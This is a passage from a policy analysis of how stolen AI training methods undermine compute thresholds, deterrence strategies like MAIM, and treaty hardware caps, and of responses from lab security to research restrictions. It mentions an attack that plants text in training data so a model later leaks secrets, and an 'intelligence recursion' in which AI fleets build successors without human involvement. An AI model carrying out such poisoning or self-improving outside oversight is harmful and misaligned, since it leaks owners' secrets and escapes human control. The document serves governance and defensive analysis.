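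The error from stolen methods is no larger than others in the same estimate. The analyst doesn't know the true utilisation, which can change the total more than twofold, and can't tell from a photograph how long the run lasted or whether the site was training one model, running hundreds of experiments or serving customers. These other errors can go either way, and better information about the site would reduce them. But stolen methods always make the rival look weaker than it is, and a perfect count of the chips wouldn't correct that.

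Once a company releases a model, analysts can compare its abilities with the computing behind it and estimate how efficient the company's methods are. The industry revised its view of DeepSeek this way. A secret government project releases no model to compare. Analysts who learned of the theft could still raise their estimate of the project's efficiency, but they would learn of it only if the victim noticed and told someone. OpenAI, for example, didn't inform the FBI when a hacker read its staff forum in 2023.

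A rival can also use a stolen method to finish training sooner on the same chips instead of building a smaller cluster. With a multiplier of 1.8 to 3.8, a 90-day run would take between 50 and 24 days. The site would be as visible as before, but a government hoping to react during training would have much less time to recognise the run, agree on a response and carry it out.

### Deterrence by sabotage

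The strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on having time to react. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce superintelligence, and with it the means to dominate everyone else. Expecting this, each side should hold back from an open bid for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

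*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper by Barnett and Scher, describes how the sabotage would escalate from cyberattacks to corrupting a rival's models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. According to the paper, the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to disrupt it.

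The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rival states could observe each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he writes that the strategy relies too heavily on chips, computing and data centres as signs of progress. New algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data could matter as much, and satellites can't photograph them. A state might therefore attack a rival that was only buying chips for an ordinary cloud service, or miss a new model architecture and fail to act. Arnold thinks the second mistake could be existential for the state that makes it.

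Stolen methods make inspectors and intelligence services more likely to underestimate a project. Judging by its chips and power use, it would look like the work of a country months behind in AI, and it might never reach the size at which the other side had planned to intervene.

Arnold's example is DeepSeek, whose reasoning model R1, built on V3, needed far less infrastructure than leading American models. He cites a report that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. By the assumptions above, V3's 2,048 chips would have drawn about 3 MW, less than the 10²⁶ run would draw with a tenfold saving. The case supports his point about chips as a measure of ability. It is weaker evidence on whether a project can stay hidden, because DeepSeek described its methods openly and the surprise was about how much it had achieved with the chips it had.

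He also argues that progress could come too fast for a rival to respond, and that the work might be spread over many laboratories. Spying itself could provoke a crisis, since it is hard to tell an agent who is monitoring a project from one who is stealing its secrets. This matters for theft because the strategy needs both powers to have spies in each other's laboratories, where they would come across the methods that make it hard to judge a rival's abilities from its chips.

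Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered Arnold and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Hendrycks edits the magazine that had published Arnold's criticism. The two agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but say this would be true of any race for superintelligence. Their strategy at least adds talks about red lines, a graduated set of responses, and inspection. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that a state would see a rival's project in time, and MAIM can't deter a project that nobody has noticed.

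The hardware argument is a more direct answer to the objection. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. For the largest runs, the argument still holds after a theft, since even with a multiplier of 3.8, a run like Grok 4's would need 59 MW of power and have to shed it as heat. The argument is much weaker for a run that needs only 4.5 MW. Stolen methods therefore threaten the strategy more if a smaller run could be decisive than if a decisive project must be among the largest in the world.

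Hendrycks and Khoja also note that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, so well-resourced states can already obtain their information. A spy who can read a laboratory's messages doesn't need to infer its abilities from its electricity use. But Arnold thinks Chinese agents probably find Western companies easier to penetrate than American agents find Chinese ones, because Chinese firms have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. If he is right, the United States would know least about the rival best placed to steal methods from American companies.

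*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted inspections could help if AI development comes to need less computing or fewer large sites. Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that early work on verification is promising. *Superintelligence Strategy* places the need for such inspections in the far future, but a country with stolen methods would need less computing as soon as it could use them.

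Detection depends largely on what the saboteur is watching for. Hendrycks and Khoja single out an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human help. They say most projections give it months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. The fleet would need chips to run on, in addition to those used for training. *The Closing Window* says that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. Thousands of copies might then need anywhere from several thousand to tens of thousands of chips, though a small cluster can often run several copies at once. Stolen inference methods would lower that number by reducing the computing needed to run a finished model. Stolen training methods would not, so the recursion could be easier to detect than the training run that made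 it possible.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that such a red line comes too late and is too hard to monitor. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and a foreign government has less information than they do. Hendrycks and colleagues expected states to gain the right to inspect one another by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to detect violations and can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect.

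MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. A developer can restart training from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Stolen methods would shorten the delay further, because the developer would still have them after losing a cluster, and 8,500 replacement chips are easier to obtain than 32,000.

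MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Observers would then have to watch factories and buildings, but wouldn't need to guess what happened inside them. The two sides would still have to agree on how much hardware to allow, and they would base that figure on the methods they knew about.

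## Would a rival use the saving to train unseen, or to train a stronger model?

A developer that becomes five times more efficient can keep all its chips busy and train a model with five times the effective compute, and most developers would rather do that than shrink the training run. If thieves do the same, their runs will be as large and as visible as before, and a compute threshold will still flag them. This is the strongest objection to the idea that stolen methods undermine the thresholds, but how much it matters depends on who the thieves are and what they want the model for.

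### Two ways to spend a gain in efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance as rising with the money its developer spends on computing. Better methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it, which they call the access effect. They also let a developer get better performance from the same budget, which the paper calls the performance effect.

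The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of FLOP a training run uses. Only the part due to better methods could bring a run under a compute threshold.

Pilz and colleagues then trace the spread of an unspecified "Capability X." Companies that spend heavily on computing reach it first, firms with moderate budgets reach it later, and individuals and academic groups reach it last. By then the heavy spenders have trained something better, so they stay ahead.

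This simple version assumes that everyone benefits from each improvement. Pilz and colleagues later drop that assumption, because leading developers now keep many methods secret, and others get them only through leaks or independent discovery. Unlike a published technique, which helps every developer, a stolen one helps only the thief, since the victim already had it. The thief therefore closes part of the gap with the leader whether it trains a smaller model or a better one. But it can at most match the leader's methods, and the leader keeps any advantage in chips.

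### Why most developers would train the stronger model

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better training methods lead AI companies to buy more chips, although many commentators expected the opposite after DeepSeek released its cheap models. Better methods make large runs more rewarding, and customers buy more AI services when prices fall, especially where AI can replace human labour. The main evidence is that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while pretraining became roughly three times more efficient each year.

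That record refutes the claim that better methods always reduce spending. It doesn't show that better methods caused the increase, because investors' hopes for AI could have driven spending up anyway. Epoch AI also accepts that the pattern could end. Spending on computers grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then declined as the market filled up. If AI stopped becoming more useful, developers would probably keep their savings instead of spending them on stronger models.

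The effect also depends on which technique is stolen. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek-V3's architectural innovations to improve even the largest runs, which encourages developers to scale up, while distillation mostly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities. A rival would therefore be more tempted to train a bigger model with a stolen architecture than with a stolen distillation recipe, which would suit a rival content with a smaller run.

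A thief that stays small to avoid notice gives up a stronger model. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives an openly speculative estimate of how much stronger, for AI systems that already match the best human professionals. Ten times the effective compute would allow about three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and performing about 1.2 standard deviations better, measured against the spread of ability within a human profession. A more cautious version of the estimate puts the gain in quality at a 20-fold improvement in rank, as if the 2,000th best engineer became the 100th best.

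The figure of 1.2 comes partly from comparing two OpenAI models on exams that people also take. GPT-4 scored 0.5 (SAT) to 1.9 (AP calculus) standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Comparisons with a Go-playing program and with human brain sizes suggested 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so 1.2 could be much too low.

The table applies this estimate and Ho and colleagues' capability formula to several multipliers. A complete theft at today's leads would give a multiplier between 1.8 and 3.8.

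| Multiplier, all spent on a better model | Gain on the capability scale | Equivalent in recent frontier progress | Redwood Research's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.10 points | 2 months | 0.3 standard deviations, 1.3 times as many copies |
| 3.8 | 0.22 points | 5 months | 0.7 standard deviations, 1.9 times as many copies |
| 5 | 0.27 points | 6 months | 0.8 standard deviations, 2.2 times as many copies |
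| 10 | 0.39 points | 8 months | 1.2 standard deviations, 3 times as many copies |

A thief who shrinks the training run to avoid detection gives up this five-month gain. That loss matters a lot to a company whose customers switch to whichever model is best, but it may matter little to a thief who has no customers.

### A state short of chips

A government that can't get enough chips has little reason to use fewer of them. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Feith (2026) cited the think tank IFP's estimates of chip production in 2026, counted in units of Nvidia's B300 chip. They put American production at about 6.89 million and the Chinese manufacturer Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. This ratio of at least 43 to 1 overstates the gap in usable computing, because Chinese developers also have imported and smuggled chips. But leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called limited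 access to advanced chips their main constraint.

A state in that position would run every chip it has, and would most naturally use a stolen method to train a better model. It could easily keep quiet about its own data centres, since it has no duty to report to foreign regulators. To hide the training site as well, it would have to scatter its chips, do without any it rents abroad and give up sales of the model.

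A model equal to last year's best wouldn't make a chip-poor state the leader. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a statistical model to separate the effect of training compute from shared progress in methods and each developer's own advantages. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to computing. That result depends on estimates of training compute, because leading developers don't publish the figures. If it is right, stolen methods would help a chip-poor state follow the leader more closely but not overtake it.

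But many uses of AI don't require a leading model. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. He attributes this partly to shortages of computing and capital, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building AI with general human-level ability. Last year's best model would be good enough for a factory or a government office. A state with those aims might well shrink its training runs to free chips for serving users rather than to avoid detection.

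The incentives are different in a conflict with an opponent who also has AI. Pilz and colleagues point to zero-sum competition such as algorithmic trading, where even a slight edge over the other side can bring most of the reward. Cyber operations are probably similar to some extent, so a state would want the strongest model it could train for them.

### A company that wants to avoid regulation

A multiplier of 3.8 would bring a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP below the EU's threshold. A company could instead keep its budget and get a model about five months further ahead. The duties it would avoid by staying below the threshold are mainly testing, reporting and security, which cost little compared with losing customers to a better model. A company competing at the frontier would therefore normally choose the stronger one.

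Compliance is harder for small companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, raises the possibility that start-ups unable to undergo even the lightest audit would not launch a product. Small companies may also not need the best model. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to specialise in fields such as finance or coding assistance, where they face less competition from the leaders. Some products also reach a point where a more accurate model no longer improves them, such as a voice-control system that already recognises its fixed list of commands.

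A company like that only needs a model equal to last year's best, and would want a cheaper run just to save money. Its model might fall under the threshold even if the company wasn't trying to avoid regulation. A revenue test wouldn't necessarily catch the company either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that thresholds based on developer size may miss small firms with influential and risky models, and gives DeepSeek as an example.

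The company would sacrifice little to keep its training run secret, because the run is legal. It only has to conceal where its methods came from. If it did stay below the threshold, it could make up some of the lost ability by having the finished model do more computing for each answer, which would raise its running costs. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who class this as a loophole in compute thresholds. The company would have a much stronger motive to stay below the threshold if crossing it meant needing a licence or facing a ban.

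### A party breaking a treaty in secret

A government that breaks a treaty cap has the strongest reason to keep its training run small, because discovery by inspectors may bring sanctions or sabotage before the run produces anything. The risk of detection limits how many chips the government dares to use, but it will still want the best model those chips can train. A stolen method makes hiding more worthwhile because the same hidden cluster can train a stronger model.

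Secrecy limits such a project. It can't buy or rent chips openly, recruit openly or sell its model, and its experiments have to share the hidden chips with the final run. Some innovations show their value only in large runs, and Epoch AI notes that this may make it hard to improve methods quickly without also increasing training compute. A hidden project may therefore need to keep stealing methods. It could ease some of these limits by preparing early. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect.

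Estimates of how much hardware a cheater could hide vary widely. Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China restrict AI chips to licensed customers. Its drafters think inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a commenter gave the median estimate for a secret project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection.

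At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, roughly nine times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A project of that size would have little need for stolen methods to train a dangerous model, but those methods would matter far more to a project with a few thousand chips.

If the treaty has stopped everyone else, any model stronger than last year's best puts the cheater ahead of every party that complied. Barnett expects the temptation to be greatest for models that can automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious. The owner could also use such a model to find the next improvements in method. One success may be enough, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and Barnett considers it infeasible to prove to other states that no copy of a model survives.

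The design of the treaty affects how much a cheater gains. A defender of Plan A argued in the same discussion that "algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". Plan A would therefore let declared projects keep adding chips while tightly restricting research into better methods. A cheater with stolen methods would still have far less computing power than the declared projects. Under the rules that Barnett describes, which are based on MIRI's draft treaty, parties that complied could keep using their existing models but couldn't train new ones above the cap. A cheater would be competing mainly with models from before the treaty.

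### Dangerous compared with what?

Whether a small training run is worrying depends on how one judges danger. One approach is to compare a model with the best of its time. The EU's legal test does this, and *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the frontier using a twelve-month window, though it acknowledges that time-based definitions have problems. By this standard, a thief who secretly trains a model as good as last year's best has achieved little, because the leading developers already have better ones.

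The case for a relative standard is that stronger models can defend against weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could find and fix software flaws before less capable models exploited them. An older model would then become less dangerous once defenders had a newer one. By this standard, a theft does harm even if the thief's training run is small, because it shortens the lead that the defence relies on.

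Other abilities do much the same harm no matter how far ahead the leaders are. Pilz and colleagues write that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Barnett also uses a fixed standard, calling a model catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm, can substantially help to build a model that does, or could be modified to do either. By that definition, a small run matters even if the leaders' models are ten or a hundred times larger, and the access effect becomes the main concern.

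Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained most of the performance of the best models. In the same data, the compute needed for a fixed score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among the major developers, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²¹, and close to 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. So better methods contributed little to the performance of the best models but greatly reduced the compute needed to match older ones. A score of 15% is far from dangerous, though, and tuning for the test may have inflated some of the small models' scores. Nobody has measured how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls.

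The fixed standard is also harder to enforce, because a regulator has to keep lowering the threshold as methods improve. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above the threshold will grow at an increasing rate even if the threshold stays the same.

Under a treaty that holds everyone else at a fixed level, the two standards give nearly the same answer, so a cheater's small training run is alarming by either. Without a treaty, they disagree most about a company that chooses only to match last year's leading model. By the fixed standard, its model could be as dangerous as the leader's was a year earlier, even if the company only wanted to save money.

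Theft would bring such a model within reach only months earlier than ordinary progress would, but those months matter a great deal for abilities that help attackers more than defenders. Pilz and colleagues argue that protective measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, depend on the time between when a leading developer discovers a dangerous ability and when it spreads to people who would misuse it.

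## What could be done to protect the thresholds?

Given today's leads, a rival that stole all of a leading developer's training methods would need only a quarter to half of the compute it would otherwise use. Developers can try to keep their methods from leaking. Governments can set the thresholds so that a saving of that size matters less, or rely on something other than compute. A subtle training method may leave no trace in the finished model, so the victim may never learn of the theft, and measures that depend on discovering it will often come too late.

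### Guarding the insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 44 ways a thief could obtain a training method, grouped into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running malicious code on a company's computers, stealing passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten backup. Three more are attacking suppliers, entering buildings, and eavesdropping on networks and rooms. Another involves AI tools, such as a coding assistant that has read a company's whole codebase and may suggest one team's secret code to an engineer on another team. The last is human intelligence, which ranges from bribery and blackmail to training a spy until he is a strong job candidate.

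Thirty-eight of these routes come from an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights. Five of the six additions reflect how little information a thief needs to take to steal a method. Someone can read an engineer's screen over their shoulder, photograph a room through a window, leave a microphone in a meeting room, question a former employee, or steer a friendly conversation at a conference towards the detail they want. In the sixth, which is more elaborate, an attacker plants text in a company's training data so that the finished model later leaks secrets.

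RAND's experts rated how feasible each route was for five classes of adversary, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state agency that puts 1,000 people and up to $1 billion into one operation. They thought even the amateur could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Human sources worried them most. These ratings are opinions rather than counts of incidents, and of the 20 experts, three specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research. But the few public cases fit their view reasonably well, since Linwei Ding was an employee and the Mercor hackers got in through a free software library.

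The main defence RAND recommends is compartmentalisation, dividing the secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. In its example, a fictional Dr. Chen chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret recipe performs with different data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. The table shows what happens at each of RAND's five cumulative security levels.

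| Level | Adversary it should stop | Examples of what it adds | What Dr. Chen receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Software that watches key computers for intrusions | The full recipe, from the other team's files |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; exit procedures for leavers | A summary, after her manager asks the other team's leader |
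| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Codenamed compartments; no personal devices; monitoring of unusual behaviour | A summary without the techniques, through a logged channel that raises an alert |
| 4 | Most state operations, with 100 people and up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment; limits on travel and remote work | The same, after two people approve it, with a mark that identifies her copy |
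| 5 | Most top-priority state operations, with up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings; vetted staff; no remote work | The same, on a storage device handed over under a two-person rule |

At level 1, a thief who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets the recipe. From level 2 up, he gets only what her team holds, and at level 5 he would need a separate operation against every compartment to get the recipe.

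RAND considers levels 1 and 2 good ordinary practice that many leading developers have probably already adopted. It infers this from industry norms, without auditing anyone, but Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax. Developers' disclosures mostly concern leaks through customers and suppliers. Anthropic has explained how it traces accounts that distil its models, and Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach. Level 3 is comparable to defence contractors' security and includes software that stops confidential data from leaving the company's systems. Such software could have stopped Ding's copying.

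At level 4, researchers would need approval for foreign travel, report relationships that could expose them to pressure, submit publications for review and work remotely only from approved places. At level 5, they might have to live on site. The buildings and staff vetting for these levels take years to prepare, and a company may need government help with them. Experts with a background in cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence services mostly thought them essential against a state. Neither group disputed that the costs were high. RAND doesn't estimate how much these measures would slow research, which a company would want to know before agreeing to them.

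Strictly separating research into compartments can also prevent discoveries, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. The history of published methods suggests that one or two discoveries account for most of a developer's advantage. If so, a thief who reaches the right compartment gets most of that advantage, however many other compartments there are.

Some level 4 measures aim to reveal a theft afterwards. A company can give each recipient a slightly different copy of a document, or plant altered recipes known as canary traps, and watch for them outside the company. These measures work if the copy or recipe surfaces, but they would not detect a foreign laboratory that reads the document, uses the method and publishes nothing.

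### Lowering the thresholds as methods improve

To keep catching models of the same ability, a regulator has to lower a threshold as fast as methods improve. The table gives the time until a tenfold cut is needed. Its last column gives the time until the limit on unmonitored clusters in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to a single chip.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Tenfold cut in a FLOP threshold due after | Cluster limit falls from 16 chips to 1 after |
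|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 30 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 19 months |
| 20 times | 9 months | 11 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 8 months |

The EU's threshold dates from August 2024. Its first tenfold cut would have been due in September 2026 if training efficiency improved 3 times a year, or in May 2025 if it improved 20 times a year.

The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission does so by delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. This is much quicker than passing a new law, as the American states would have to do. The Commission has not yet used this power to change the figure.

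One reason for caution about lowering the threshold is that it would catch many harmless models. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so a tenfold cut would have brought at least that many under the EU's heavier rules. They would include DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10²⁴. *The Closing Window*, which favours strict limits, treats no existing model as catastrophically dangerous, so by that standard all of them would be false alarms.

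How much a false alarm matters depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If a developer only has to notify the authorities and run some tests, a false alarm does little harm. Heim and Koessler would also let regulators impose precautionary safeguards at the threshold, provided that developers could drop them later if they proved unnecessary. A regulator could combine a low threshold for notification with a higher one for expensive duties. Heim and Koessler add that a threshold should rise if experience shows that the models it catches pose little risk, so thresholds shouldn't automatically move in only one direction.

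Adjusting the threshold to the published state of the art doesn't deal with theft, because a regulator can't see the stolen methods. Lowering it by a fixed margin would work whether or not anyone discovered the theft. To catch a run that a complete theft had shrunk by a factor of 3.8, the EU would set its threshold at about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵. The lower threshold would also catch DeepSeek-V3, whose efficiency came mainly from a published design, and it would apply to every honest developer.

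A treaty body would need the same power. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes an international agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, that could lower the limit on computing to compensate for better algorithms. Chips would report their use to the agency. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body's decisions, so if either had stolen an efficient method and was using it below the cap, it could block a reduction.

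### Limiting the clusters that nobody watches

Inspectors cannot enforce a FLOP cap on a training run they don't see, so the draft treaty also limits the size of unmonitored clusters. The limit is 16 chips, which three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. Separate machines count as one cluster if links faster than 25 gigabits a second connect them, a higher speed than connections outside data centres reach. Scher and colleagues chose these numbers so that private individuals would almost never break the rule by accident.

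The memory limit targets distributed training. In its simplest form, each site holds a full copy of the model and exchanges results with the others only occasionally, so slow links are enough. A site with little memory can't hold a large model. At 16 bits per weight, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 1,340 gigabytes, and training needs more memory for the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Participants would have to train a smaller model or use much faster links to divide one model among the sites. However, some methods, such as shorter number formats, reduce the memory needed, and stealing one would weaken the memory limit just as stealing other techniques weakens a FLOP cap.

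Governments could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored chips. Under the draft treaty's optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. With stolen methods that made training 3.8 times as efficient, the same cluster could match that run in a little over six months. Cutting the limit to four chips would restore the two-year delay, but a university department with a single eight-chip server would then have to move its work to a monitored facility. Further cuts would eventually bring home computers under the limit. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those, and that doing so would be morally undesirable.

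At monitored sites, inspectors must tell permitted work from forbidden training. The treaty would let them use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check the declarations. They could also have operators connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, running a finished model needs far less communication between chips than training one, so a site could still serve customers but could hardly train models. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off. Military data centres could have less intrusive checks, which would make the treaty easier for the United States and China to accept but might look unfair to other countries.

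Governments could prepare for this now without agreeing to any limit. *The Closing Window* recommends building mechanisms into new chips that report where the chips are and can't be switched off. It also recommends selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers, who could rent computing instead. Governments could take both steps without knowing which methods a rival has. Both would leave more of the world's computing with a few large companies, and the location mechanisms would have to withstand tampering by states, which nobody has yet shown they can do.

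### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware can't last unless governments also slow the improvement of methods. Their draft treaty would restrict research that significantly improves general-purpose models or sharply reduces the compute they need. It would also restrict research on distributed training, on training methods meant to evade the caps, and on more efficient AI chips. An international office would classify each kind of restricted work as either controlled, meaning subject to monitoring, or prohibited. Nobody in a member state could fund, teach, host or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate science, would remain unrestricted.

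They call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but accept them here because they expect the treaty to fail otherwise. As a precedent they cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether that rule is constitutional remains unresolved. AI research would also be much harder to restrict, because universities all over the world teach the methods and the software to try them is free, whereas atomic secrets began in a few government laboratories.

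To check compliance, Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of people able to advance the frontier, which they estimate at thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use spies. At monitored sites, inspectors would use the list of approved techniques to help spot the results of forbidden research.

Much research doesn't need a monitored site, though. Barnett's study of 36 training techniques found that a limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them, and the treaty leaves twice that many chips unmonitored. Research outside monitored sites would have to be found through interviews. According to *The Closing Window*, these might fail because researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research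 too. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, tracking people will achieve much less.

It would be hard to keep restrictions on AI research from harming other sciences. A better optimiser or a more efficient way to process long texts helps a model for finding drugs as much as a general chatbot, so researchers in the exempt fields would lose tools that others could no longer develop. Scher and colleagues hope that the damage outside AI would be negligible, but admit that the restrictions within AI may have to be broad.

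Restricting publication without also stopping the discovery of new methods would be worse than doing nothing about theft. Followers now get part of the leaders' progress from open research. If the leaders kept discovering methods and nobody published any, followers would gain more from a theft, even before the lead grew. Regulators would also lose the publications that now show them how fast methods are improving.

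### Triggers other than compute

Testing what a model can do would catch a dangerous model however its developer trained it, so it is the natural response to stolen methods. Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests are a better guide to risk than compute, but they object that tests are much harder to carry out and come too late for a first filter. They suggest supplementing a compute threshold with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, and with user counts, to catch the most widely used. User counts would identify a commercial model built with stolen methods only after its release, and would miss a secret government model.

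Testing also requires agreement about what counts as dangerous. *The Closing Window* points out that benchmarks often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to convert scores into a level of risk or to set clear red lines.

A regulator could use compute and test scores together, and question any developer whose model performs much better than expected for the computing used to train it. A thief would then have to invent a history for his method. But honest companies can differ in how much performance they get from the same computing, and the difference can be larger than the gain from stealing all of a leading company's methods today. GPT-5 and Grok 4 may be an example. The regulator would therefore have to question many developers before it found a thief, if it found one at all.

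A law could also regulate the company instead of the model, using its size or research spending as the trigger. The three American state laws do this in part, by adding duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A trigger based on research computing spending would cover a developer before any training run, even if the developer deliberately kept each run small. The level would be difficult to set. A trigger of $1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but missed Z.ai and MiniMax, whose models are close behind the leaders' on a small fraction of OpenAI's budget.

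Theft could distort this measure more than it distorts FLOP. In the extreme case, a thief with a complete recipe could skip the experiments and cut spending tenfold, while the compute for the final training run fell by less than a factor of four. Most companies would probably spend the savings on further research. A small company that only wanted to match last year's model would not, and it is also the most likely to fall below a compute threshold.

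Closer supervision would help with any of these triggers. *The Closing Window* recommends that developers report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and also mentions outside audits and resident inspectors. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. An inspector at an AI company could see the training records and talk to the people who ran the experiments, and might notice a method that the company had not developed through its own experiments. American and European inspectors could not do this in a foreign state's laboratory without a treaty.

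### Prosecution and sanctions

By late 2026 the United States had convicted Ding, imposed sanctions on his company and four others, and issued an official warning about distillation. Prison deters employees who live within reach of the court, but does little to the organisation that receives the method. Sanctions can hurt that organisation if it is a company that needs foreign investors, suppliers or customers, but they have little effect on a state laboratory. A court can forbid a company to use a stolen method, but it can't make the engineers forget it or enforce the order in another country.

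Ding's sentence of less than a year was also light compared with the value of such secrets. In RAND's fictional example, the recipe Dr. Chen asks about is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. Other judges may be stricter, and one case can't show whether the law deters anyone.

Better security makes a prosecution more likely to succeed. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that keeps its training recipe in an open chat channel has a weak case. The separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment at RAND's level 3 would show that an employee knew what he was handling, and the logs would show what he took.

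A public case also alerts regulators and intelligence analysts to a rival's better methods. But victims may not report a theft, because doing so reveals poor security. If the victim never notices the theft, nobody brings a case, and the people most likely to know about it are the thief's own engineers. *The Closing Window* recommends legal protection for whistleblowers at domestic developers, but that wouldn't help an engineer in a foreign government's laboratory.
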